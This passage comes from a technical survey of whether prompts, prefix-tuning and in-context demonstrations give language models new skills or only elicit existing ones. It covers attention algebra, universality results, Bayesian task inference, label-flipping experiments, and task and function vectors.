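Without the prefix, the score would be $t_i^\top H t_j$ alone. To see what happens to the ratios, suppose that the prefix takes the same share $\alpha$ at every token. The parts that do not depend on $j$ then cancel, and the attention that token $i$ gives to "France" ($F$) relative to the colon ($c$) satisfies

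$$\ln\frac{a'_{iF}}{a'_{ic}} = (1-\alpha)^2 \ln\frac{a_{iF}}{a_{ic}} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, b^\top H (t_F - t_c)$$

The first term on the right weakens the original preference, and the second adds a new one that depends on the prefix. If the original ratio is 1.5 and the prefix's share is one half, a value of 5 for $b^\top H(t_F - t_c)$ raises the ratio to about 3.9. A value of −5 reverses the preference, and the colon gets about 3.2 times as much attention as "France". The same prefix could not have changed this ratio in the first layer, so it could not have done so in the model that failed to learn descending order, which had only one layer.

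In this simplified model, each new term still depends on only one of the two tokens, apart from the shares $\alpha$. The prefix can therefore increase the attention certain tokens receive from every token that can attend to them, but it cannot create a new rule about pairs, such as "attend to digits equal to the current one". Fine-tuning can create such a rule because it changes $H$. Counting occurrences seems to need a rule of this kind, which is consistent with the prefix's failure on that task. However, real transformers have nonlinear MLPs between their attention layers, and these can turn a simple shift into a complicated change that differs from token to token. Petrov and colleagues offer evidence, but not proof, that prefixes remain weak in deeper models.

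In the abstracts of the October 2023 manuscript and a workshop version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov and colleagues called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In the abstract published at ICLR in 2024, they replaced "strictly" with "potentially". They also changed the manuscript's claim that these methods "cannot" learn tasks requiring new attention patterns to "may not be able to". The softer claims match what they proved. However, they still stated without qualification that a prefix cannot change the relative attention pattern, which is true of one layer with fixed inputs but false of a whole model.

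Petrov and colleagues argue that since prompts cannot create new skills, adversarial prompts that make a model misbehave must be exposing skills that its safety training masked but did not remove. This inference requires the strong claim that prompts can never create new skills. If a prompt can sometimes produce behaviour that the model did not have, a successful attack doesn't by itself show that the behaviour was already there.

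### Attention in large language models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes significantly alter attention in large language models. They trained a prefix of 32 vectors for LLaMA2-7B-Chat to name the emotion in Reddit comments. They then took the attention weights in the model's final layer, discarded the part that went to the prefix, rescaled the rest and compared the result with the original model's attention. This is the right test for attention within the query, but they applied it to only one comment and one bank customer's question, and they show the differences as heatmaps without measuring their size. These two examples illustrate the effect of depth, which the algebra already predicts, but don't show how large it usually is.

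Wang and colleagues measured changes in representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of representations have the same geometry. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, similarity to the original model was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. They treat these figures as a close approximation of changes in attention because prefix-tuning intervenes only in the attention layers. This doesn't follow, because in the single-layer formula a prefix changes a head's output through the term $\alpha_i W_V s$ even when every ratio of attention within the query stays the same.

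The method that they propose provides better evidence about whether fixed attention is what holds prefixes back. They trace the weakness of prefix-tuning to the fact that prefix and input compete for a fixed total of attention. If all tokens scored equally, 32 prefix vectors would take half the attention from an input of 32 tokens but only about 3% from one of 992. A prefix therefore drowns out a short input and has little effect on a long one. PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition by leaving the head's ordinary output $t_i$ intact and adding a separate term:

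$$t'_i = t_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector that token $i$ uses to compute its scores, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $M$ is a trained matrix. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one example per category and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Subject of Wikipedia abstracts | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
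| Questions about dates | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |

Like a prefix, PrefixMemory-Tuning cannot change relative attention within a layer, because $t_i$ contains the original weights unchanged. Yet it outperformed LoRA on all three tasks, so this limit cannot explain why prefix-tuning did so badly. But these tasks probably draw on skills the model already had, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like counting, where Petrov and colleagues found the sharpest failure.

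### What some transformer could do

A different line of theory asks which functions prompts can produce, without regard to attention. Its results seem to contradict each other until one separates two claims. Let $f_\theta(P, x)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$ for prompt $P$ and query $x$. One claim is that suitable weights exist:

$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall g \;\; \exists P: \quad f_\theta(P,\cdot) \approx g$$

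That is, a single transformer can imitate any function $g$ in a large class, given the right prompt. The other claim is that a model with particular weights $\theta$, such as LLaMA2-7B-Chat, can do this. Even if suitable weights exist, pretraining may not produce them.

Petrov and colleagues built an example of suitable weights in the 2023 manuscript. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are $10^{10}$ possible rules for a model that answers one token with one token. A prompt of one ordinary token can select at most ten of these rules, while a single trained vector can select any of them. The vector has ten entries, and the $k$-th entry encodes the answer to token $k$. The constructed model looks up the entry for the query and outputs the answer. It can follow any rule, but its attention never depends on the content of the query, and it carries out the same lookup every time. A prompt can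 therefore give a model a completely new input-output rule even when the model's processing is only a fixed lookup.

Petrov and colleagues doubt that pretrained transformers work like lookup tables, but their small test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggests that free vectors reach outputs that single tokens do not. Prompting the model with each of its 32,000 tokens alone produced 24,426 distinct continuations. When the researchers varied one free vector instead, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

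Other researchers have proved the existence claim for much broader classes of functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) showed that some transformer, with the right soft prompt, can approximate any Lipschitz function from sequences to sequences, meaning any function whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. The paper also constructed datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. A year after their theorem on attention, Petrov, Torr and Bibi published their own universality result, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), which they proved for transformers with suitable weights. This result is consistent with the attention theorem because a long prefix adds a term that varies with the query, and a function can be built out of such terms without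 changing how the query's tokens attend to each other.

### What a given transformer can do

Most of these proofs assume free vectors, whereas users write text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made of ordinary tokens and find limits that hold for every choice of weights. For certain sets of queries, no transformer has a text prompt for every possible set of answers if prompt length can grow only polynomially with answer length. Intuitively, there are too few prompts. A thousand yes-or-no questions have about $10^{301}$ possible sets of answers, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows only about $10^{225}$ prompts of 50 tokens. A deterministic model gives one set of answers per prompt, so 50-token prompts cannot produce most of the possible sets. This limit does not apply to free vectors, because their entries can, in principle,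 store any amount of information.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt can be too short or too long. If a transformer fails a task without a prompt, adding one much shorter than the task is unlikely to make it succeed. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer to all queries that share a length and a last token. This resembles the competition for attention described in PrefixMemory-Tuning, with the prompt's share growing until the query has little influence. Prompts whose length is proportional to the task avoid both problems. The accompanying experiments are only small proofs of concept, so it is unknown how strongly these effects appear in large trained models.

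Even when a suitable prompt exists, finding it may be infeasible. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given transformer has a text prompt that solves a given task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently. A failed search for a prompt is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

None of these limits depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, supply that part with a Bayesian account. A model trained on sequences from many tasks approaches an ideal predictor, which averages the predictions of all those tasks and weights each task by its probability given the text so far:

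$$P(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ stands for a task and $x_{<n}$ for everything before the next token $x_n$, including the prompt. The prompt can make some tasks more probable and others less, but it cannot add a task that pretraining gave zero probability.

Genewein and colleagues test this on coin flips. They train networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the target coin lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of six flips with one head gives an estimate of 0.25, and two further heads would raise it to 0.4. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads gives 0.206 and makes the estimate far more stable. A long enough text prompt is therefore sufficient for any single task that pretraining covered.

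Prompting is not enough when the target is a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. The ideal predictor considers only those two coins and quickly settles on one as it sees flips. No prompt can make the trained network do this. A prompt of mostly tails would favour the first coin, mostly heads would favour the second, and equal numbers would make the network strongly favour a fair coin. Training a soft prompt did not solve this, but changing the weights did. A prompt can therefore fail even when every part of the target, here both coins, was in the pretraining data.

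Soft prompts also had effects that the Bayesian account doesn't predict. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors outperformed the best possible six-flip prompt. Soft prompts even made untrained transformers predict well. These networks have no pretrained skills to elicit, so soft prompts can do more than elicit skills. The result does not extend to text prompts, because soft prompts put the network into states that no sequence of tokens produces.

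The Bayesian limit is hard to apply to a large language model. Genewein and colleagues count a task as substantially novel only if it requires behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the pretraining mixture. A coin bias that never occurred in training would not qualify. Nobody knows the full mixture of tasks in a large model's training text, and a model that has learned general procedures may cover tasks that never appeared there. Finding out whether a rule such as "blick for European countries" lies outside the mixture therefore requires experiments on trained models.

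## Do demonstrations teach a task or only identify it?

In the Bayesian account of Genewein and colleagues, a prompt can change how probable familiar tasks are, but it cannot introduce a task that pretraining gave zero probability. Researchers have tested whether this limit holds for language models by altering the labels in demonstrations and measuring accuracy. These tests bear on whether a model can follow an input-output rule it did not already have.

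### The task as a hidden variable

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They observe that a document usually keeps to one pattern, as when a short biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model must infer which pattern a document follows to predict the next word well, and Xie and colleagues argue that the same inference identifies the task in a prompt.

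Let $\tau$ be a task and $D$ the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the task after the demonstrations:

$$p(\tau \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \tau)\,p(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(D \mid \tau')\,p(\tau')}$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in pretraining, and $p(D \mid \tau)$ is the probability of the demonstrations if $\tau$ is the task. If the query $x$ fits all the tasks equally well, as "France:" does here, the prediction for an answer $y$ is

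$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid x, \tau)\,p(\tau \mid D)$$

As an invented example, suppose a model knows only two tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its language, and its training text contained four times as many lists of languages as lists of capitals. The prior probability of the capitals task is then 0.2. Real lists are untidy, so suppose also that the correct capital follows a country with probability 0.6 in a list of capitals and 0.1 in a list of languages. Each demonstration such as "Spain: Madrid" then multiplies the odds of the capitals task by six.

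| Capital demonstrations | Probability that the task is capitals | Probability of "Paris", averaging over tasks | Probability of "Paris", using only the likelier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last column follows a variant proposed in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), in which the model uses only the most probable task. Its answers can change suddenly when a different task becomes the most probable, whereas averaging changes them gradually.

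In both versions, the demonstrations affect only the probabilities of the tasks. The term $p(y \mid x, \tau)$, which maps a country to an answer once the task is given, does not contain $D$. This closely matches Zhang and colleagues' claim that prompts mainly serve as cues to the intended task. However, the formula describes which answers a model gives, not how it produces them. A model could satisfy it with one circuit for both tasks or with a separate circuit for each.

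Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the correct task outweighs the others as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. The weight of a wrong task relative to the correct one changes by a factor of $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. In the example, $r = -\ln 6 \approx -1.79$, so the wrong task's relative weight falls by a factor of six per demonstration, on average. The main obstacle is that prompts don't resemble ordinary documents. Unlike a biography, a list of demonstrations jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof therefore requires each demonstration to carry enough information about the task to outweigh these misleading jumps, and it assumes that pretraining included the correct task.

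To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations when the prompts followed one of the five. In-context learning failed when the prompts followed new patterns, and also when the models were pretrained on only one pattern, which left nothing to infer. These results fit the theory well, but training on five patterns does little to encourage a general way of learning new ones, and large language models train on far more varied text.

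### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence for recognition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 demonstrations of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, but replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the task's labels. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two ways of scoring the possible answers for each model. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six.

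Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. If the models had been learning the rule from the input-label pairs, random labels should have ruined their answers. Recognition explains the result easily. Randomly labelled reviews still show that the inputs are reviews and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", which is enough for a model that already associates praise with "positive".

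Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing their inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With the usual scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the correct set. The models therefore relied on the demonstrations for information about the kind of input and the possible answers, even though the pairing of inputs with labels mattered little.

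Random labels are a fairly mild test, since half of them are correct on average when there are only two options. Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained further to learn from demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice, but its performance in classification fell by nearly 10%. Some datasets also differed from the average. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

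MetaICL's insensitivity to labels is relevant to the visual models that PromptPath extends, because they also train on prompts with demonstrations. Min and colleagues suggest that such training encourages a model to rely on the simplest features of a prompt and ignore the rest. If the same happens in visual models, shallow adaptation may be partly a result of their training. The analogy is loose, though, because the correct output for an image is usually another image rather than one of a few words.

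The experiment shows that models can do without correct pairs on tasks they already know, but not that they would ignore the pairs in a task they don't know. Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from demonstrations if "learning" means capturing the relation between inputs and labels, but that models do learn in a broader sense, by adapting to the inputs, the labels and the format. They also predicted that in-context learning might fail where the model had not already learned the relation in pretraining. Testing this prediction requires labels from which the model cannot guess the rule.

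### Separating recognition from learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They define task recognition as prediction that depends on the demonstrations' inputs and labels but not on how they are paired:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model that relied only on task recognition would answer "Paris" for France as readily after "Spain: Tokyo, Japan: Madrid" as after the correct pairs. Task learning requires the pairs because only they contain the new rule.

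This definition of recognition is narrower than the Bayesian one. In Bayes' rule, the pairing of inputs with labels affects $p(D \mid \tau)$, so wrong pairs count as evidence against a task. The task may still be more probable than any alternative, which would explain why random labels do so little harm.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first used natural wording and correct labels, so both abilities could help. The second used natural wording and random labels, so only recognition could help. The third removed all instructions and consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol, such as a number. For example, a prompt might label every positive review "1" and every negative review "0". Since a model may already associate "0" with something negative, the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols for each test question.

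With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly constant as models grew and as demonstrations increased from 8 to 32. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while large models improved steadily as the number increased. At 16 demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model were as accurate with symbols as with natural wording and correct labels. Scale helped less on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

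These findings limit what we can conclude from the random-label experiment. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer with 16 demonstrations. Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels in that range, but the difference grew with larger models and more demonstrations. Recognition therefore describes small models well but leaves out much of what larger models do.

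Factors other than model size also matter. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities during pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They found that the abilities compete, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning. When the researchers adaptively combined two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

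### Labels that contradict what the model knows

Pretraining gives a model no reason to favor one arbitrary symbol over another as a label, but flipped labels are harder to follow because they contradict what the model learned. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped some or all of the labels in the demonstrations, so that "positive" marked negative reviews, but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the flips would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them would fall below 50%.

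With 16 demonstrations per class and every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped rule perfectly would have given about 9.7%, so the model followed it most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, which have up to 175 billion parameters, never fell below chance.

The comparison within Google's PaLM family is the most reliable evidence about scale, because its models differ only in size. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several of its models, which may also have differed in training. PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels. Versions that Google had further trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance, but they did better than the originals when Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels. Instruction training therefore made the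 models better at learning new labels but made the familiar meanings harder to override.

These results are evidence against the view that models only recognize the task. Flipping the labels changes only which label goes with which review, so the accuracy of a model that ignored the pairing could not fall far below chance. But failing to follow flipped labels isn't good evidence that a model cannot learn. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 model learned to use arbitrary symbols as labels, so its trouble with flipped labels may come from the conflict with their familiar meanings.

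*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to flipped and unrelated labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. If "reversed sentiment" is one of the model's tasks, with a prior probability of one in a thousand, and each label follows the rule with probability 0.9, then each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the reversed task by nine. The reversed task becomes more likely than the ordinary one after four demonstrations, and an ideal reasoner would be almost certain of it after the 32 that Wei and colleagues used.

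This reply makes the account hard to refute, because whether or not a model follows the flips, the result can be attributed to how high its prior for the reversed task was. Testing the account requires either independent evidence about the prior or much longer prompts. Enough demonstrations should overcome any prior unless it is zero, in which case no prompt should be long enough. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gives some evidence on length, reporting that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even at the largest number of demonstrations tested for each task.

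Wei and colleagues also gave models a task with no familiar meaning. Each input was a list of 16 random integers between 1 and 1,000, labelled according to whether a hidden linear formula gave a value above or below a threshold. After 32 labelled examples, the largest version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, beat chance by 19 percentage points, while smaller versions beat it by at most 9. With only 100 test questions, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so the largest model's result is unlikely to be luck, but the smaller models' results are hard to distinguish from chance. The model can't have recognised this particular formula from its training text, but it might have recognised a more general task, such as giving each input the same label as the most similar examples.

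All the models in these label experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The sizes at which learning appeared depended on those models and their training, so they are a poor guide to what a model of the same size does in 2026.

### Where in-context learning falls short of fine-tuning

In-context learning usually gives lower accuracy than fine-tuning on the same examples. Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *TART*, asked whether the model's representations lack the necessary information or the model fails to use it. They split the difference with a linear probe that they trained for each task on the model's representations:

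$$A_{\text{FT}} - A_{\text{ICL}} = (A_{\text{FT}} - A_{\text{probe}}) + (A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{ICL}})$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of fine-tuning (FT), in-context learning (ICL) or the probe. Bhatia and colleagues call the first term on the right the representation gap and the second the reasoning gap. If fine-tuning scored 90%, the probe 85% and in-context learning 65%, the 25-point difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning would consist of a 5-point representation gap and a 20-point reasoning gap.

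Across three model families and six binary classification tasks, the reasoning gap accounted for up to 79% of the difference. So the representations contained most of the information needed for good answers, but the models' outputs didn't reflect it.

The reasoning gap could mean that the models represent a task well without processing the query accordingly, as the shallow view holds, but it also includes anything else that makes the model's answers worse than the probe's. A model biased towards answering "positive" would have a reasoning gap even if it had sorted the reviews correctly. The probe may also owe some of its accuracy to its own training on the labels. The main limitation is that the measurement doesn't compare how a model processes the same query under different prompts, so a model whose computation changed with the prompt, but in an unhelpful way, would show the same gap.

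The models were also small. The published breakdown of the gap comes mainly from GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, which is much smaller than the models in which Pan and colleagues found task learning. The breakdown may therefore describe models that had barely begun to learn from pairs.

The remedy that Bhatia and colleagues propose is more revealing about the relation between learning and computation. They trained a separate transformer, the TART module, only on artificial classification problems. For each problem they drew a new vector $w$ at random, and labelled each input $x$ as 1 with probability

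$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(\alpha \langle x, w \rangle)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets how noisy the labels are. The module never receives $w$, so it must infer the rule from labelled inputs. On new problems, its predicted probabilities came within 2% of those from a logistic regression fitted to each problem separately.

Bhatia and colleagues then froze the module and fed it representations from language models, compressed to 16 numbers per example. On 14 text classification tasks, the module outperformed ordinary in-context learning by an average of 18.4 points and came within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. The frozen module also worked with representations from a vision model and a speech model.

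The TART module learns a new input-output rule from each set of examples, which counts as task learning by any behavioural test. But it can do this by reusing one general learning method, a kind of regression, rather than a finished skill for each task. As with the lookup model that Petrov and colleagues constructed, the module's ability to follow a new rule therefore does not prove that its procedure changes with the prompt.

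### Changing the task halfway through a prompt

A prompt that switches tasks tests how quickly a model gives up its earlier conclusion. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers to predict the outputs of two kinds of function from examples:

$$y = x^\top w \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = \frac{(x^{\odot 2})^\top w}{\sqrt{3}}$$

Each input $x$ has two coordinates. The linear function on the left takes their weighted sum, and the quadratic function on the right squares them first. Every sequence used new weights $w$, and no training sequence switched functions. In the test, the prompt contained up to 20 examples of one function, then up to 20 of the other, and the model had to predict an output of the second function.

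Predictions on quadratic queries got worse as the number of earlier linear examples increased. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before, and the interference persisted. Models trained on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries, while models trained on a random mixture throughout were the least robust.

Interference of this kind doesn't show that a model is only recognising tasks, or that it is learning badly. We would expect the same interference in the Bayesian example with capitals and languages. Three capital demonstrations raise the probability of the capital task to 0.98. If each language demonstration counts as strongly in the other direction, two of them still leave it at 0.6, and a third only brings it back to the prior of 0.2. A reasoner that assumes one task per prompt will treat the old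 examples as valid evidence, and the transformers' training sequences supported that assumption. The old examples would also reduce the accuracy of a model that fitted a single function to all the examples.

Rød and colleagues offer their results as evidence about mechanisms, not as a measurement of large pretrained models. However, they cite an earlier test by Coleman and colleagues in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered questions about short stories perfectly when each story had its own prompt, but with about 75% accuracy when a single prompt contained eight stories. The task was the same in both cases, so the drop shows interference between the stories' contents and is little evidence about the effects of changing the rule.

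### Several processes behind one answer

Suppose a model passes the test from the first section by labelling France "blick" after seeing other European countries labelled that way. It might have copied the label of the most similar demonstration, looked up France's continent, or fitted a boundary between the two groups of countries, as the TART module would. A well-chosen query can distinguish some of these explanations. If Tunisia, labelled "dorp", is the demonstration most similar to Malta, a model that copies would label Malta "dorp", while a model that uses the continent rule would label it "blick". But no query can distinguish two processes that always give the same answers.

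Xie and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers on artificial text. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, without the attention layers of a transformer. Despite this difference, both kinds of network improved as demonstrations were added, and in one comparison the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy against 84.7% for the best transformer. The latent-task account predicts the improvement in both, so we can't tell from the improvement which components a network uses.

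A model that fails to learn new rules could still change its computation by using different attention heads for the different tasks it recognises. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their own results, a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching it to something from pretraining, which they say could count as an advanced form of recognition. Resolving this requires evidence from inside the model. For example, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that largely different attention heads support task recognition and task learning in models including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

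## Can a fixed vector replace the demonstrations?

If demonstrations only identify the task the user means, a researcher could save that information as one vector, delete the demonstrations, and insert the same vector with each new query. Experiments of this kind test how closely the effect of demonstrations resembles a constant shift in the model's representations.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations $D$ into a task vector $v(D)$, and the later layers use that vector to answer the query $x$:

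$$F(D, x) \approx g(x, v(D))$$

If this is right, the later layers can do without the demonstrations themselves. To test it, Hendel and colleagues wrote prompts with arrows, such as "Spain → Madrid, Japan → Tokyo, France →", and took the hidden state of the last arrow as the task vector. For capitals, the procedure would be:

1. Give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Italy →", and save the last arrow's state at some layer $L$.
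2. Give the model "France →" with no demonstrations.
3. When this second run reaches layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps information about France out of the vector, and the second run includes no demonstrations, so the later layers can't use them. The researchers chose $L$ by measuring accuracy on a separate set of queries, and a middle layer always worked best. Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the procedure kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

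The vector is placed on the arrow, which comes after "France", and tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the states of "France" are the same as they would be without demonstrations. The arrow's new state contains nothing about France either, so the information needed to produce "Paris" must reach the arrow through attention above layer $L$. For these tasks, then, demonstrations can have most of their effect without changing how the model processes the country's name. This is good evidence for the shallow view, although the tasks were simple and every answer was a single token.

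In an ordinary prompt, the later layers could still attend to the demonstrations. To test whether they rely on them, Hendel and colleagues inserted one task's vector into a prompt with demonstrations of another task. With demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. So by the middle layers, the state at the final arrow largely determines the task, even when the demonstrations show a different one.

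### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from selected attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the final token over many prompts for a task $t$, which gives $\bar a_t$ for that head. They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. A head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

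$$p(y \mid \tilde D, x;\ a := \bar a_t) - p(y \mid \tilde D, x)$$

Here $\tilde D$ stands for the shuffled demonstrations. Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest values, which in GPT-J meant ten out of 448. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs,

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_t$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. Whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote a state, Todd and colleagues added their vector to the final token's state, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including naming capitals and giving antonyms.

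| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only the queries that each model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. The vector recovers much more when the prompt includes shuffled demonstrations. These still show the format and the possible answers, which Min and colleagues found to matter more than pairing inputs with the correct answers. The function vector seems to supply the missing rule well, but it supplies the other information in demonstrations less reliably.

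Accuracy also depends on how researchers build the vector. When Todd and colleagues added the average of GPT-J's whole final state instead of the selected heads' outputs, accuracy without demonstrations reached only 9.5%. A poor result with one vector therefore doesn't show that a better one would fail.

The vectors work even in text that looks nothing like the original prompts. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J gave an antonym after 'The word "x", means' from 1.5% to 55.2%. Task vectors also occur in models that don't process text. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies how they emerge in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (2024), by Hojel, Bai and colleagues, looks for them in MAE-VQGAN, the type of image model used in PromptPath's two-dimensional tests. *Understanding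 Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), by Dong, Jiang and colleagues, cites it as evidence that task vectors are effective in large visual models. If a vector can replace the demonstration picture and its label in such a model, the premise that demonstrations serve as cues holds for the kind of model that PromptPath extends. The premise that the query always follows the same pathway would still need separate evidence.

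### One vector, many effects

A vector that is the same for every query need not have the same effect on every query. If a function vector worked like word-vector arithmetic, adding it to "hot" would give "cold" and adding it to "cold" would give "hot":

$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}, \qquad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would have to be zero. Yet the antonym vector works, so the model must do more than add a fixed offset to each word. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, and inferred that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow.

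The MLP parts of the network could produce such effects. Imagine a detector that adds "Paris" to the state with strength

$$\max(0,\ f + c - 1.5)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the state carries "France" and $c$ is 1 if it carries the capitals vector. With "France" alone the sum is negative and the detector does nothing. With the vector as well, it responds with strength 0.5. For "Kenya" the same vector leaves this detector inactive and activates the one for "Nairobi". A languages vector would leave both inactive and activate the detectors for "French" and "Swahili" instead.

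In this invented model, the prompt only adds a constant vector, yet activation patching would find different detectors behind "Paris" and "French". When a fixed vector can replace the demonstrations, this shows that information about the task can be separated from the query, but not that the later layers process the query in the same way under every task. Todd and colleagues liken function vectors to references to functions in a computer program, because the vector triggers a procedure without performing it.

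### Tasks that defeat a single vector

Dong and colleagues conjectured that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all those in the original prompt. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* renames this the "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" conjecture. The conjecture leads to a prediction about which tasks will fail.

The argument starts from a transformer with one simplified attention layer, in which inputs and answers are vectors. After demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, its prediction for a query $x$ is

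$$\hat y \propto \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

so each demonstration contributes its own answer, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. If a task vector supplies only one blended pair $(x_v, y_v)$, the sum shrinks to

$$\hat y \propto y_v\,(x_v^\top x)$$

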